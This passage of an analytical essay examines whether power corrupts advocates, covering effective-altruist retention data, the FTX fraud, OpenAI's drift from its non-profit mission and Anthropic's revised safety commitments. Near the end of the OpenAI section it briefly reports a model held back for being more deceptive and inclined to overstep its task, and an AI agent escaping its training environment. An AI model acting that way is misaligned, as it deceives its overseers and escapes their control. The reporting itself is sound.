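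Insiders can do some good, since they see test results that outsiders do not and may be able to delay a launch. People who joined Anthropic for safety reasons have relied on this argument. A new employee could make it harder to abuse by writing down what she expects to change within two years and which decisions would make her resign, then giving the list to a friend who doesn't work in AI.

### What 10 per cent a year would do

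For the speed of drift, Buterin quotes a figure from Hoeijmakers's post, about 10 per cent a year among effective altruists. Take 100 donors who each invest $1 million at 7 per cent, and suppose that a tenth of those who are still loyal to the original aim abandon it each year. The money serving that aim changes by a factor of

1.07 × 0.90 = 0.963

so it shrinks by 3.7 per cent a year and halves in about 18 years. By then the 100 donors have $338 million between them. About 15 of them are still loyal, and they hold $51 million. The other 85 hold $287 million and want something else. The plan would have failed even though the investments did well, and it would have left a lot of power with people who no longer share its purpose.

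But Hoeijmakers did not use 10 per cent in his own argument. He went on to say that a donor can reduce drift by legally committing her money and appointing trustees, and his best guess for a strongly committed donor who did so was 2 per cent a year. The loyal money then grows by a factor of 1.07 × 0.98 = 1.049 a year and doubles in less than 15 years. At 7 per cent growth, the plan breaks even when drift is about 6.5 per cent. His 2 per cent was a guess, and several readers thought 7 per cent growth too optimistic; slower growth would lower the break-even point. Whether waiting pays therefore depends on whether the 10 per cent applies to the donor in question.

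### Where the figure came from

Hoeijmakers linked to three sources without describing them. Michael Dickens, who published *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* on the same day in July 2020, named three sources that suggested the same rate to him. These are probably the ones Hoeijmakers linked to.

The earliest is Joey Savoie's *Empirical data on value drift* (2018). Savoie listed 38 people he had met in his first year in the movement, about five years earlier. He included only people who had considered themselves effective altruists for at least six months, had acted on it, and had stayed in touch with him. Of the 16 who had given roughly half their income, or a comparable amount of time, nine were still doing so. Of the 22 whose commitment was closer to a tenth, eight had kept it up. Savoie counted any clear fall in commitment as drift, but not a switch between causes.

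Seventeen of the 38 had kept going, a loss of about 15 per cent a year. But most of those who left the top group had dropped to the lower level of commitment rather than giving up altogether.

The *EA Survey 2018 Series* used a survey of the whole movement to estimate how many people stay. About 1,500 people took the survey in 2014. In 2018, only 885 respondents said they had joined by 2014, which suggests that about 40 per cent had left, though some may just have stopped filling in surveys. Matching respondents by e-mail address instead suggested that only about 16 per cent had stayed, but people change their addresses. An older estimate from pledge records put the share who stayed at 74 per cent.

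The third source concerns the Giving What We Can pledge, whose members promise to give at least 10 per cent of their income for life. Wildeford (2019) found that about 40 per cent of members in the survey had not reported giving that much in a particular year. This is a snapshot, so nobody can turn it into a yearly rate of drift without knowing when each person stopped, or whether they ever started. The figure is also inflated, because some people give two years' donations at once. When Wildeford averaged donations over 2015 and 2016, 69 per cent of members were on track.

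So the 10 per cent figure is a rough average of three sources: one man's acquaintances, a count of missing survey respondents, and a count of pledges unpaid at one point in time. It mostly describes ordinary supporters, while the power-first plan depends on the most committed people.

Benjamin Todd, who ran the careers charity 80,000 Hours, looked for data on that group in *More empirical data on value drift* (2020). He found that about ten of the 69 people who attended a retreat in 2014 had dropped out by 2020, but only one of the 24 speakers and none of the 14 staff had. He combined this with five other sources to estimate how many people in different groups would become less involved over five years. The last two columns below convert his estimates into yearly rates and apply them to money growing at 7 per cent.

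| Group | Less involved after five years | Per year | Yearly change in money serving the first aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 highly engaged people with close ties to the movement | 10% | 2.1% | +4.8% |
| The 2,000 or so most engaged | 20% | 4.4% | +2.3% |
| Keen supporters with fewer ties | 30% | 6.9% | −0.4% |
| Pledgers who are not otherwise involved | 40% | 9.7% | −3.4% |

Todd's figures support the plan, at least for the core of the movement. But they rest on small groups, and he and his colleagues decided who had dropped out, partly from personal knowledge. A later check, *Some 2021 CEA Retention Statistics*, fits his estimate for the 2,000 most engaged. About six of 129 people, or 4.7 per cent, seemed to have left jobs at effective altruist organisations in a year.

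### Retention since 2020

Todd warned that his data came from years without a major scandal. A major scandal followed in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed. *Nerds and cool kids* reports that 84 per cent of people in a large survey at the end of that year said they would probably still be involved in three years' time. But Rethink Priorities, the research group behind the survey, asked again a year later and found that 39 per cent of respondents had become less engaged over the previous year. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences, reported moderate falls in engagement with its programmes in 2023 and 2024, then growth of 20 to 25 per cent in 2025. The growth isn't a measure of drift, because newcomers can replace people who leave.

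Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* concluded that pledgers were dropping out faster than the organisation had previously thought, although those who stayed gave more over time. In 2025, the organisation reported that only about 30 per cent of pledgers were recording donations five years after they signed. Recording is optional, and several people commenting on Jeff Kaufman's *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization* (2023) said they had kept the pledge without reporting it, one of them for ten years. But when Giving What We Can surveyed people who had stopped recording, it found little sign that most of them were still giving.

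Much of the loss comes early. Only 59 per cent of pledgers recorded a donation in their first year, and Kaufman's charts show a steep initial fall followed by losses of roughly 2 to 6 per cent a year. A constant 10 per cent rate therefore overstates drift among people who have stayed for several years and understates it among new recruits.

### Leaving a movement is different from being corrupted

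These figures measure whether people keep giving, answering surveys or working for certain organisations, not what power does to them. Most of those who stopped had gained no power. They had graduated, moved to another city, had children or become interested in something else. Marisa Jurczyk interviewed 18 members for *Value drift in the effective altruism movement* (2019). Most reported no significant drift, and those who did often blamed losing touch with the community, competing values or burnout.

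Effective altruists dispute whether this is value drift. *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift* distinguishes value drift from lifestyle drift, in which a person's circumstances make it harder to act on values she still holds. One woman replied to Savoie that after she had a baby, people in the movement kept assuming she no longer cared about having a large impact, while nobody asked the child's father whether he planned to stay at home. She found the assumption insulting because it was untrue.

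People may also leave because they have learned something. Wildeford was once active in the atheist movement and left when he no longer thought reducing religion's influence was important. Another former atheist activist said that her values had not changed and that effective altruism served them better. On the definition used here, such changes are value drift only if the person's earlier self would have rejected them, and none of the surveys covered that. Savoie found that most of those who fell away had been very confident that they would stay altruistic, so they had at least not expected it.

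People also leave effective altruism at a fairly ordinary rate. *Retention in EA* estimated, with wide error bars, that the movement probably keeps its engaged members better than Southern Baptist megachurches do, and about as well as vegetarianism does, or slightly worse.

Only one finding comes close to the question of power, and it points the other way. Wildeford found that people who earned more than $100,000 were far more likely to keep the pledge than those who earned less than $30,000. A tenth of a large income is easier to spare, so this doesn't show that money makes people more faithful. A high salary is also not the same as control over other people.

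Retention data can also miss the change that critics fear. A director who comes to care more about her own position than about the cause will keep coming to conferences, so Todd's method would count her as a success. It would also have counted Bankman-Fried as a success until the week his company failed.

Dickens pointed out another danger, which the average rate of drift doesn't show: a few donors held most of the movement's money. If 100 people hold $1 million each and 2 per cent of them drift every year, the movement loses a little at a time. If one person holds the whole $100 million and has a 2 per cent chance of drifting each year, there is a 30 per cent chance that the movement will have lost all of it after 18 years. The expected loss is the same, but in the second case all the money depends on one person's character.

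### Sam Bankman-Fried

Bankman-Fried took the plan further than anyone else. In 2012, while studying at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he met William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, who suggested that he could do a lot of good by taking a well-paid job and giving the money away. Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street and donated about half his salary. In 2017 he co-founded his own trading firm, Alameda Research, and in 2019 he opened FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Investors valued FTX at $32 billion in early 2022. He said he would give away almost everything he made, especially to prevent pandemics and disasters caused by AI, and he became one of the largest political donors in the United States.

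In November 2022, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and the company could not pay them. Alameda had taken about $8 billion of their money, which had gone to loan repayments, investments, property and political donations. A year later, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024, a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Bankman-Fried seems to have been no more cautious or honest before he was wealthy, which is evidence against the idea that wealth changed him. In April 2018, when Alameda was about six months old, his co-founder Tara Mac Aulay and roughly half the staff left, partly because of concerns about risk management and business ethics. In July 2019, only a few months after FTX opened, its programmers gave Alameda a special exemption that let its account fall below zero. On the same day, Bankman-Fried told the public that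 Alameda's account was just like everyone else's.

Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk also followed from a theory. He argued that a rich man gets little from a second billion dollars, but a charity can use it almost as well as the first, so an altruist should accept much larger risks than a selfish investor would. Hoeijmakers's post contains a mild version of this argument, for donors who invest their own money. In March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said, with some caveats, that he would play and keep playing.

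Each round of that game raises the expected value by 2 per cent, since 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected value has risen by about 22 per cent, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51 to the power of 10, or about one in 840. Someone who reasons this way is dangerous once he has enough power to place the bet, even if power hasn't corrupted him.

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had dated Sam Bankman-Fried, testified that he did not think rules against lying and stealing fitted his utilitarian ethics, which judged acts only by their consequences. Her testimony suggests a settled view rather than a late lapse. But Ellison had pleaded guilty and was hoping for a lighter sentence, and former colleagues who remember warning signs are looking back with knowledge of FTX's collapse. Shortly after the collapse, Bankman-Fried agreed in messages to a journalist that his talk of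 ethics had mostly been a front, but he later disputed that reading. If it was a front, he had no altruistic aims for power to change.

Sam Bankman-Fried's conduct at FTX is mostly a case of power revealing traits he already had. He already favoured large risks and was casual about rules, and customers' deposits let him act on both traits at a far greater scale. Selection also played a part, because a cautious trader would have been much less likely to build a $32 billion company in three years. Incentives probably explain the timing of his worst decisions. In June 2022, lenders demanded their money back from Alameda, and using customers' deposits postponed its collapse. Wealth may still have made him more reckless than he was in 2018, but nobody measured his judgement before and after.

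The clearest evidence of change at FTX is Ellison's testimony. She said that when she joined Alameda, she would not have believed that she would one day send false balance sheets to lenders or take customers' money, and that she grew more comfortable with that kind of conduct over time. If she was telling the truth, this fits the definition of value drift, because her earlier self would have rejected what she came to accept. But working for Bankman-Fried seems to have changed her more than holding power of her own did. Advocates who join a powerful organisation may therefore need to worry about its leader's values as much as about how authority will change their own.

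### The case for seeking influence anyway

Bankman-Fried is only one case, and other billionaires have funded effective altruism for years without defrauding anybody, so defenders of the power-first plan can fairly say that his case does not show how often the plan goes wrong. Their answer to drift is to rely on legal structures more than on character. Dickens cites a quick look by the economist Philip Trammell at foundations and other institutions from roughly the last thousand years. For those that were meant to last and had well-defined values, Trammell put the combined risk of drifting or losing their assets at about 0.5 per cent a year. At that rate, the calculation strongly favours waiting. However, Trammell called the figure very tentative, and institutions that failed early may have left fewer traces.

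Hoeijmakers acknowledged that legal structures also have a drawback. The main reason to wait is to learn, but a fund that cannot change its aims cannot act on what its trustees learn about those aims. He suggested letting trustees choose their own successors. This leaves room for learning, but it resembles the way some SPD leaders took turns nominating one another, and outsiders could not remove trustees whose values had all drifted.

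Another defence is that if scrupulous people refuse power, others will use it. This is a serious argument, because someone will decide how to regulate AI whether or not safety advocates are present. But any ambitious person can say that his rivals would be worse, so the argument fails Buterin's test unless it comes with limits that those rivals would also accept.

Advocates can avoid part of Buterin's objection by using their influence as they gain it. Savoie recommends building skills and experience in ways that do good immediately, for example by working at a charity instead of taking a prestigious job first. An official who argues for safety every year leaves a record, and her colleagues can see if she stops. Each unpopular argument may lose her a promotion, so an egotist would have to make the same sacrifices for years to pass as sincere. The drawback is that the official may have less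 power when the critical moment comes.

Dickens proposes that large donors divide their money among several independent holders, so that a change in one person's values cannot redirect all of it. He thinks donors rarely do this partly because they don't trust other people to keep the right values. But most of Savoie's contacts who drifted away from effective altruism had trusted themselves to keep their values.

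## OpenAI: from a non-profit for humanity's benefit to a commercial company

Unlike Bankman-Fried, who kept control of his fortune and promised to use it well, OpenAI's founders tried to build their promise into the organisation. They set it up in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion committed by donors. OpenAI (2015) announced that it would work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and would share any patents with the world. In March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round at an $852 billion valuation, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank.

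OpenAI has plainly drifted from its mission if being a non-profit was part of that mission. But if the non-profit structure was only a means of making AI benefit everyone, the company could have dropped it and kept its purpose.

### The promises of 2018 and their later wording

OpenAI's mission concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that its primary duty was to humanity and that it would avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also pledged that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

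The pledge had a weakness from the start, because OpenAI would decide when it applied. If a rival thought it had a 60 per cent chance of success, OpenAI could put the chance at 40 per cent, or doubt that the rival cared enough about safety, and keep competing. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI left the pledge out of the new principles it published in April 2026. The nearest equivalent in *Our principles* is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, but this does not commit it to giving up its lead to anyone.

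OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement, reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), is better known but weaker evidence. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that the 2024 version kept only a sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. But OpenAI had already described its mission in almost those words in its 2018 charter, which dealt with safety separately. The 2024 version also dropped the phrase about financial return, which seems more significant because the company by then had investors who expected a return.

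### What the founders wanted before they had power

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the lawsuit made many of the founders' early emails public. The emails show that several founders cared a great deal about control of OpenAI years before it was powerful.

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Defenders of the power-first plan make the same argument, that rivals would be worse.

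By 2017 the founders thought they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money, and they fell out over who would run it. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares, control the board at first and be chief executive. That September, the research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and another founder, Greg Brockman. He warned Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control" of AGI. Musk had said he did not want that, but Sutskever thought his conduct in the negotiations suggested otherwise. Sutskever also told Altman that he and Brockman did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motive.

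In private notes from the same year, which also came out through the lawsuit, Brockman asked what would take him to $1 billion. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes out of context.

These documents count against the idea that power changed the founders, since some of them wanted control or wealth before they had much of either at OpenAI. Selection explains this more easily, because a project to build what may be the most powerful technology in history will attract people who want to be in charge of it. But the emails are a poor sample, because each side in the lawsuit publicised the ones that helped its case. People can also want control for unselfish reasons. Sutskever and Brockman resisted Musk's terms partly because they feared that one man could become a dictator, and Musk said he had the same fear about Google.

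### The cost of computing

OpenAI says it took investors because AI research became very expensive. When it created a for-profit arm in March 2019, OpenAI (2019) said it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, because the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power. Donors had given the non-profit only about $130 million of the $1 billion they had committed. Musk, who had left the board in February 2018, also wrote to the others that December that they needed billions of dollars a year immediately or should forget it.

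The new arm was a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Few investments ever grow that much, though that of Compartamos's owners grew about 250-fold. Until they reached the cap, OpenAI's investors had as much reason to want profit as any other shareholders.

OpenAI took investors because it needed computing, but it needed that much computing only if it had to build AGI itself. In its charter, OpenAI argued that it did, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". A laboratory that only studied safety could have done a great deal with $130 million. The founders therefore chose the strategy that required so much money, and changing strategy was much harder after they had taken it. In 2019 OpenAI still said that it would focus on developing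 technology, not commercial products, and that it hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI. It began selling access to its models the next year.

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman argued that three safeguards in the company's structure kept these incentives in check: the pledge to assist other projects, the cap on returns, and the non-profit, which governed the company and could override its commercial interests. The cap was meant to ensure that the company would not chase unlimited value and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. The non-profit still has formal control, but OpenAI abolished the cap in 2025 and left the pledge out of its principles in 2026. By Altman's reasoning, OpenAI's incentives are now worse than in 2023.

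### The board removes Altman and takes him back

In June 2023, Altman told an interviewer that people should not trust any one person with this technology, and that it was important that the board could fire him. The board fired him on 17 November, with four of its six directors voting to remove him: Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who both had ties to effective altruism. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it.

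More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave. Many owned a financial stake in the company and had expected to sell part of it at a high price. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered them jobs. Sutskever changed his mind and signed the employees' letter. Within five days Altman had his job back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on the board.

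The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but little power in the sense used here, because the employees and Microsoft controlled the resources that OpenAI needed. If the board had held firm, most employees might have moved to Microsoft, where no non-profit would have supervised their work. Even a director who was sure that Altman should go could reasonably have thought this more dangerous than reinstating him.

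The board also handled the matter badly. It gave the staff almost no explanation, so they had little reason to side with it. Sutskever later testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and that much of his evidence came from one executive, Mira Murati. Toner said afterwards that Altman had withheld information for years, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

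A law firm reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board. OpenAI's summary of the review, published in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about the safety of its products, and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board. If the review was right, the employees reversed a mistake. But they had threatened to leave before anyone had investigated, and they would have had the same financial reasons to do so if the directors had been right. The outcome could also discourage future directors from trying to remove him.

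### Who left, and what their leaving changed

The founders of Anthropic had left OpenAI by early 2021, and a second wave of departures followed the board crisis. In May 2024 Sutskever resigned, followed within days by Jan Leike. They had led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and OpenAI dissolved it almost as soon as they left. Leike complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI had publicly pledged 20 per cent of its computing resources to the team, according to Lawfare, but Leike said the team had been struggling to get enough.

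By that August, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at the company. He told Fortune (2024) that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "individually giving up." Miles Brundage, who led a team on preparing for the effects of advanced AI, left in October (Meyer, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, 2024). Not everyone left in protest. Obsolete, a newsletter on AI, listed two senior safety researchers, John Schulman and Lilian Weng, who ended up at a start-up that Murati had founded, and people can have many reasons to join a new company besides objections to their old one.

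There is no sign that these departures changed what OpenAI's leaders wanted. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with them about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", so his leaving probably did not change those priorities. But departures can change what an organisation does even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 30 people in a company of 100 would object to a risky launch. If 14 of them leave, the objectors fall from 30 per cent of the staff to 19 per cent. If the company then hires 100 people who are keen on its products, and only five of them would object, the figure falls to 11 per cent.

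Hiring has probably changed OpenAI more than departures have. David Robinson, who resigned from its safety team in October 2026 after three and a half years at OpenAI, described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). Most of the staff must therefore have joined after ChatGPT made OpenAI famous. They applied to a successful technology company rather than the charity that people applied to in 2016.

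### The restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control of the company. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025. The company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Ordinary shares replaced those with capped returns.

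| Owner | Approximate share, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, the original non-profit | 26% |
| Microsoft | 27% |
| Employees and other investors | 47% |

The Foundation also received a right to more shares if the company's value rises enough. Its 26 per cent stake may already have fallen. If the $852 billion valuation of March 2026 includes the $122 billion of new money, the new investors bought about 14 per cent of the company, which would reduce the Foundation's stake to about 22 per cent.

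The Foundation controls the company regardless of these percentages, because it appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a launch, and the company's directors must consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety. This is a strong check on paper, but at the time of the restructuring almost the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards, so the Foundation's directors would mostly be supervising themselves.

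The attorneys general got further than the board had in 2023. They could have gone to court to block the deal, and employees and investors could not pressure them by threatening to leave. They also negotiated before the restructuring took effect, when OpenAI still needed their consent. CGAP was in a similar position when it made its grant to Compartamos, but it set no conditions on interest rates.

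Musk's lawsuit ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a money-making business behind his back. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge adopted that finding and dismissed his claims.

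The verdict was a complete victory for OpenAI but provides little evidence about its conduct. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury did not rule on whether the company had violated its non-profit purpose. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* adds that the court would otherwise have had to decide whether the founders misused Musk's donations and broke promises in order to enrich themselves. PBS reported the other founders' reply that Musk had known about their plans all along. The verdict gives that reply some support, because the deadline for suing depended on when he had reason to know. Musk has vowed to appeal.

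### Whether power changed Altman

Altman has been at the top of OpenAI from the start, so he is the obvious person to examine, but there is little evidence that he changed. Sutskever doubted his motives in 2017 and accused him of dishonesty in 2023. If the accusations are true, they suggest a lasting trait rather than a change, but both come from the same colleague, so they do not confirm each other. Altman told the United States Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, which is evidence against simple greed, though someone who wants influence may not need shares.

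The best evidence that Altman changed is the contrast between his remark in June 2023 that the board should be able to fire him and his return after it did so that November, which led to three of the directors losing their seats. He may have sincerely valued the board's power to fire him until it threatened him. He may also have said what a chief executive was expected to say, or still have believed in the principle but thought that this board had misused its power. To tell which is true, we would need to know what he would have accepted as a fair dismissal before he faced one.

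Altman seems to think that the prospect of power affects people. According to Euronews, he wrote in April 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. The founders' quarrel of 2017 fits that description, but they were competing for power they hoped to have one day, so the quarrel cannot show how holding power affects someone.

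Incentives explain more of OpenAI's course than any change in Altman does. The company needed money to stay at the front of the field, so it sold products and hired people to make them. A different chief executive with the same strategy would have felt much the same pressure. Staying ahead may then have become an end in itself, which is called goal displacement, but outsiders can hardly tell that apart from a sincere belief that OpenAI must lead to make AI safe.

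### The safety decisions of 2026

Commercial pressure does not always win at OpenAI. In September 2026 the company gave up a major launch, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said this was because the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more inclined to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). OpenAI confirmed that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). That month it also paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment in which it was training.

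These decisions are better evidence than statements of principle because OpenAI gave something up by making them. The sacrifice was limited, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A purely commercial company might also hold back a deceptive product to avoid lawsuits, regulation and angry customers. Still, the decisions show that OpenAI's leaders will accept a delay when their own tests reveal a danger, though not what they would do if the evidence were ambiguous and a rival were about to overtake them.

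On 30 November, Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender humanity's control over its future. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. A perplexity of 8 is roughly equivalent to choosing the next word from eight equally likely options.

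As Constantin pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that did not. The proposal also commits OpenAI to less than the 2018 pledge did. Under the pledge, OpenAI might have had to give up the race alone, while the proposed limits would hold its rivals back too. OpenAI answers that cautious companies will fall behind without shared rules, and that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". That is a reasonable argument for coordination, but a leader who mainly wanted to protect his company's position could make it as easily as one who feared disaster.

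Robinson gave a much less favourable account. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI works by trial and error, fixing its safeguards after problems appear, and that this guarantees periodic failures that grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to plan slowly and build in layers of backup, as nuclear power plants do, so that one mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers. In November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

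Robinson is only one person, and people who resign are usually less satisfied than those who stay. But he did not accuse anyone of bad faith. As Constantin reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026), he called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices", and blamed the sprint from one launch to the next. If he is right, replacing OpenAI's leaders with more sincere ones would do little good unless the new leaders could also slow down.

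His criticism is compatible with the decision on Astra. OpenAI's tests caught that model before release, but its precautions failed to contain the agent that escaped in September. Jackson gave the company credit for holding Astra back but still objected that a private company should not make that decision. The Foundation's safety committee could in principle have stopped the launch, but the executives did not want to go ahead, so the episode did not test whether the committee could overrule them.

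## Anthropic: a company founded on safety that became one of the most powerful in AI

Anthropic is the closest test of whether more sincere leaders would do better, because its seven founders left OpenAI after arguments over safety and built a rival. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #86* (2026) that the company, which makes the Claude family of AI systems, sold more than $81 billion of shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

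Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, explained the plan behind the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Many organisations can build powerful AI, so he thinks the danger depends heavily on how they build it. A careful company could develop safety methods and publish them for others to copy. It could also attract talented people, which would press its rivals to be more careful. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices won them over. Once a few recruits have named a practice, he writes, those companies become much more interested in it.

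He calls this a "race to the top", and admits that the leading company can do more to pull the others upward but also speeds up the whole field. In 2023 Anthropic gave another reason for working near the front, writing that many safety methods could only be tried out on large models. On either argument, the company needs money, computing power and a place among the leaders before it can do much good. That makes it structurally power-seeking in Ngo's sense. Buterin objects to working from within because an egotist could give the same reasons.

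### Fears that came before the company

Some commentators think AI companies talk about extinction to raise their share prices or to win rules that shut out competitors. Alexander (2026) replied in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the companies' leaders voiced the same fears before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he debated the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told a podcast that he hoped rival laboratories could cooperate on safety. Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories to avert an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

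Alexander also pointed to people with no AI products to sell. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad.

This is good evidence that Amodei did not invent his fears for investors, but much weaker evidence that he still acts on them, since Yudkowsky's revolutionary is sincere too. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei argued in 2019 that OpenAI should scale up its language model as fast as possible, but not release it immediately. Microsoft was about to deliver ten thousand advanced chips, and he wanted to use all of them at once, which many colleagues thought absurd. So two years before he had a company to run, he already believed that a person worried about AI should try to stay ahead.

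### The disputed promise about the frontier

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research instead of releasing it. Around that time, several people left conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not push the frontier, the level of the most capable AI systems. One was Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. The writer Gwern Branwen, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones to the public, and would let a competitor move first.

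Anthropic's first two public models fitted that description. Then in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said went beyond what anyone else offered. Some employees later said that holding back had been a strategic priority for a time, but never an explicit commitment.

The listeners may have heard a promise when Amodei had only described a plan. He may also have spoken vaguely, changed his mind, or let people who were useful to him believe something he did not mean. Of these explanations, only a change of mind could be value drift, and even that might have been learning. In October 2026 he wrote that the race to the top works far better from the frontier, a lesson he said he had "learned repeatedly". But investors and recruits had relied on what they understood him to say. Someone who changes such a plan for good reasons can tell them so, and the critics found no evidence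 that anyone at Anthropic did.

### A safety policy under revision

Written commitments are easier to check than remembered conversations. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which said that when a model's capabilities reached a defined level of danger, the company would need matching safeguards before it went further. Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford to pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, wrote in March 2024 that Anthropic would "scale and deploy only within the confines of the RSP."

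These are the main changes to Anthropic's commitments since then:

| Date | Change | Circumstances or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| After the 2023 version | Dropped the commitment to plan for a pause | Anthropic did not list the change |
| October 2024 | Dropped the promise to define tests for the next level of danger before training models at the current one | Anthropic acknowledged the change only in the notes to a later version |
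| May 2025 | Stopped requiring protection against theft by staff who had access to systems that process a model's weights, the numbers that make it work | A week later it released the first model that needed this level of security |
| February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable | Rivals would carry on regardless |
| September 2026 | Promised outside evaluators access like that of employees | Outsiders could verify its conduct |
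| November 2026 | Promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones | A first step towards a speed limit |

Anthropic kept many of its safety practices. It still tests models for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity and publishes reports on the risks. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that METR, an independent evaluator, questioned the methods behind one of these reports but agreed that the risk was low.

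The change of February 2026 matters most. Futurism quoted Anthropic's argument that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That may well be true, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. By 2026, however, the policy had only partly done what Amodei hoped. He had wanted it to press competitors into similar commitments and eventually to inspire binding law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies, but no strong federal law followed. A sincere person could abandon a promise that was meant to start a movement and didn't.

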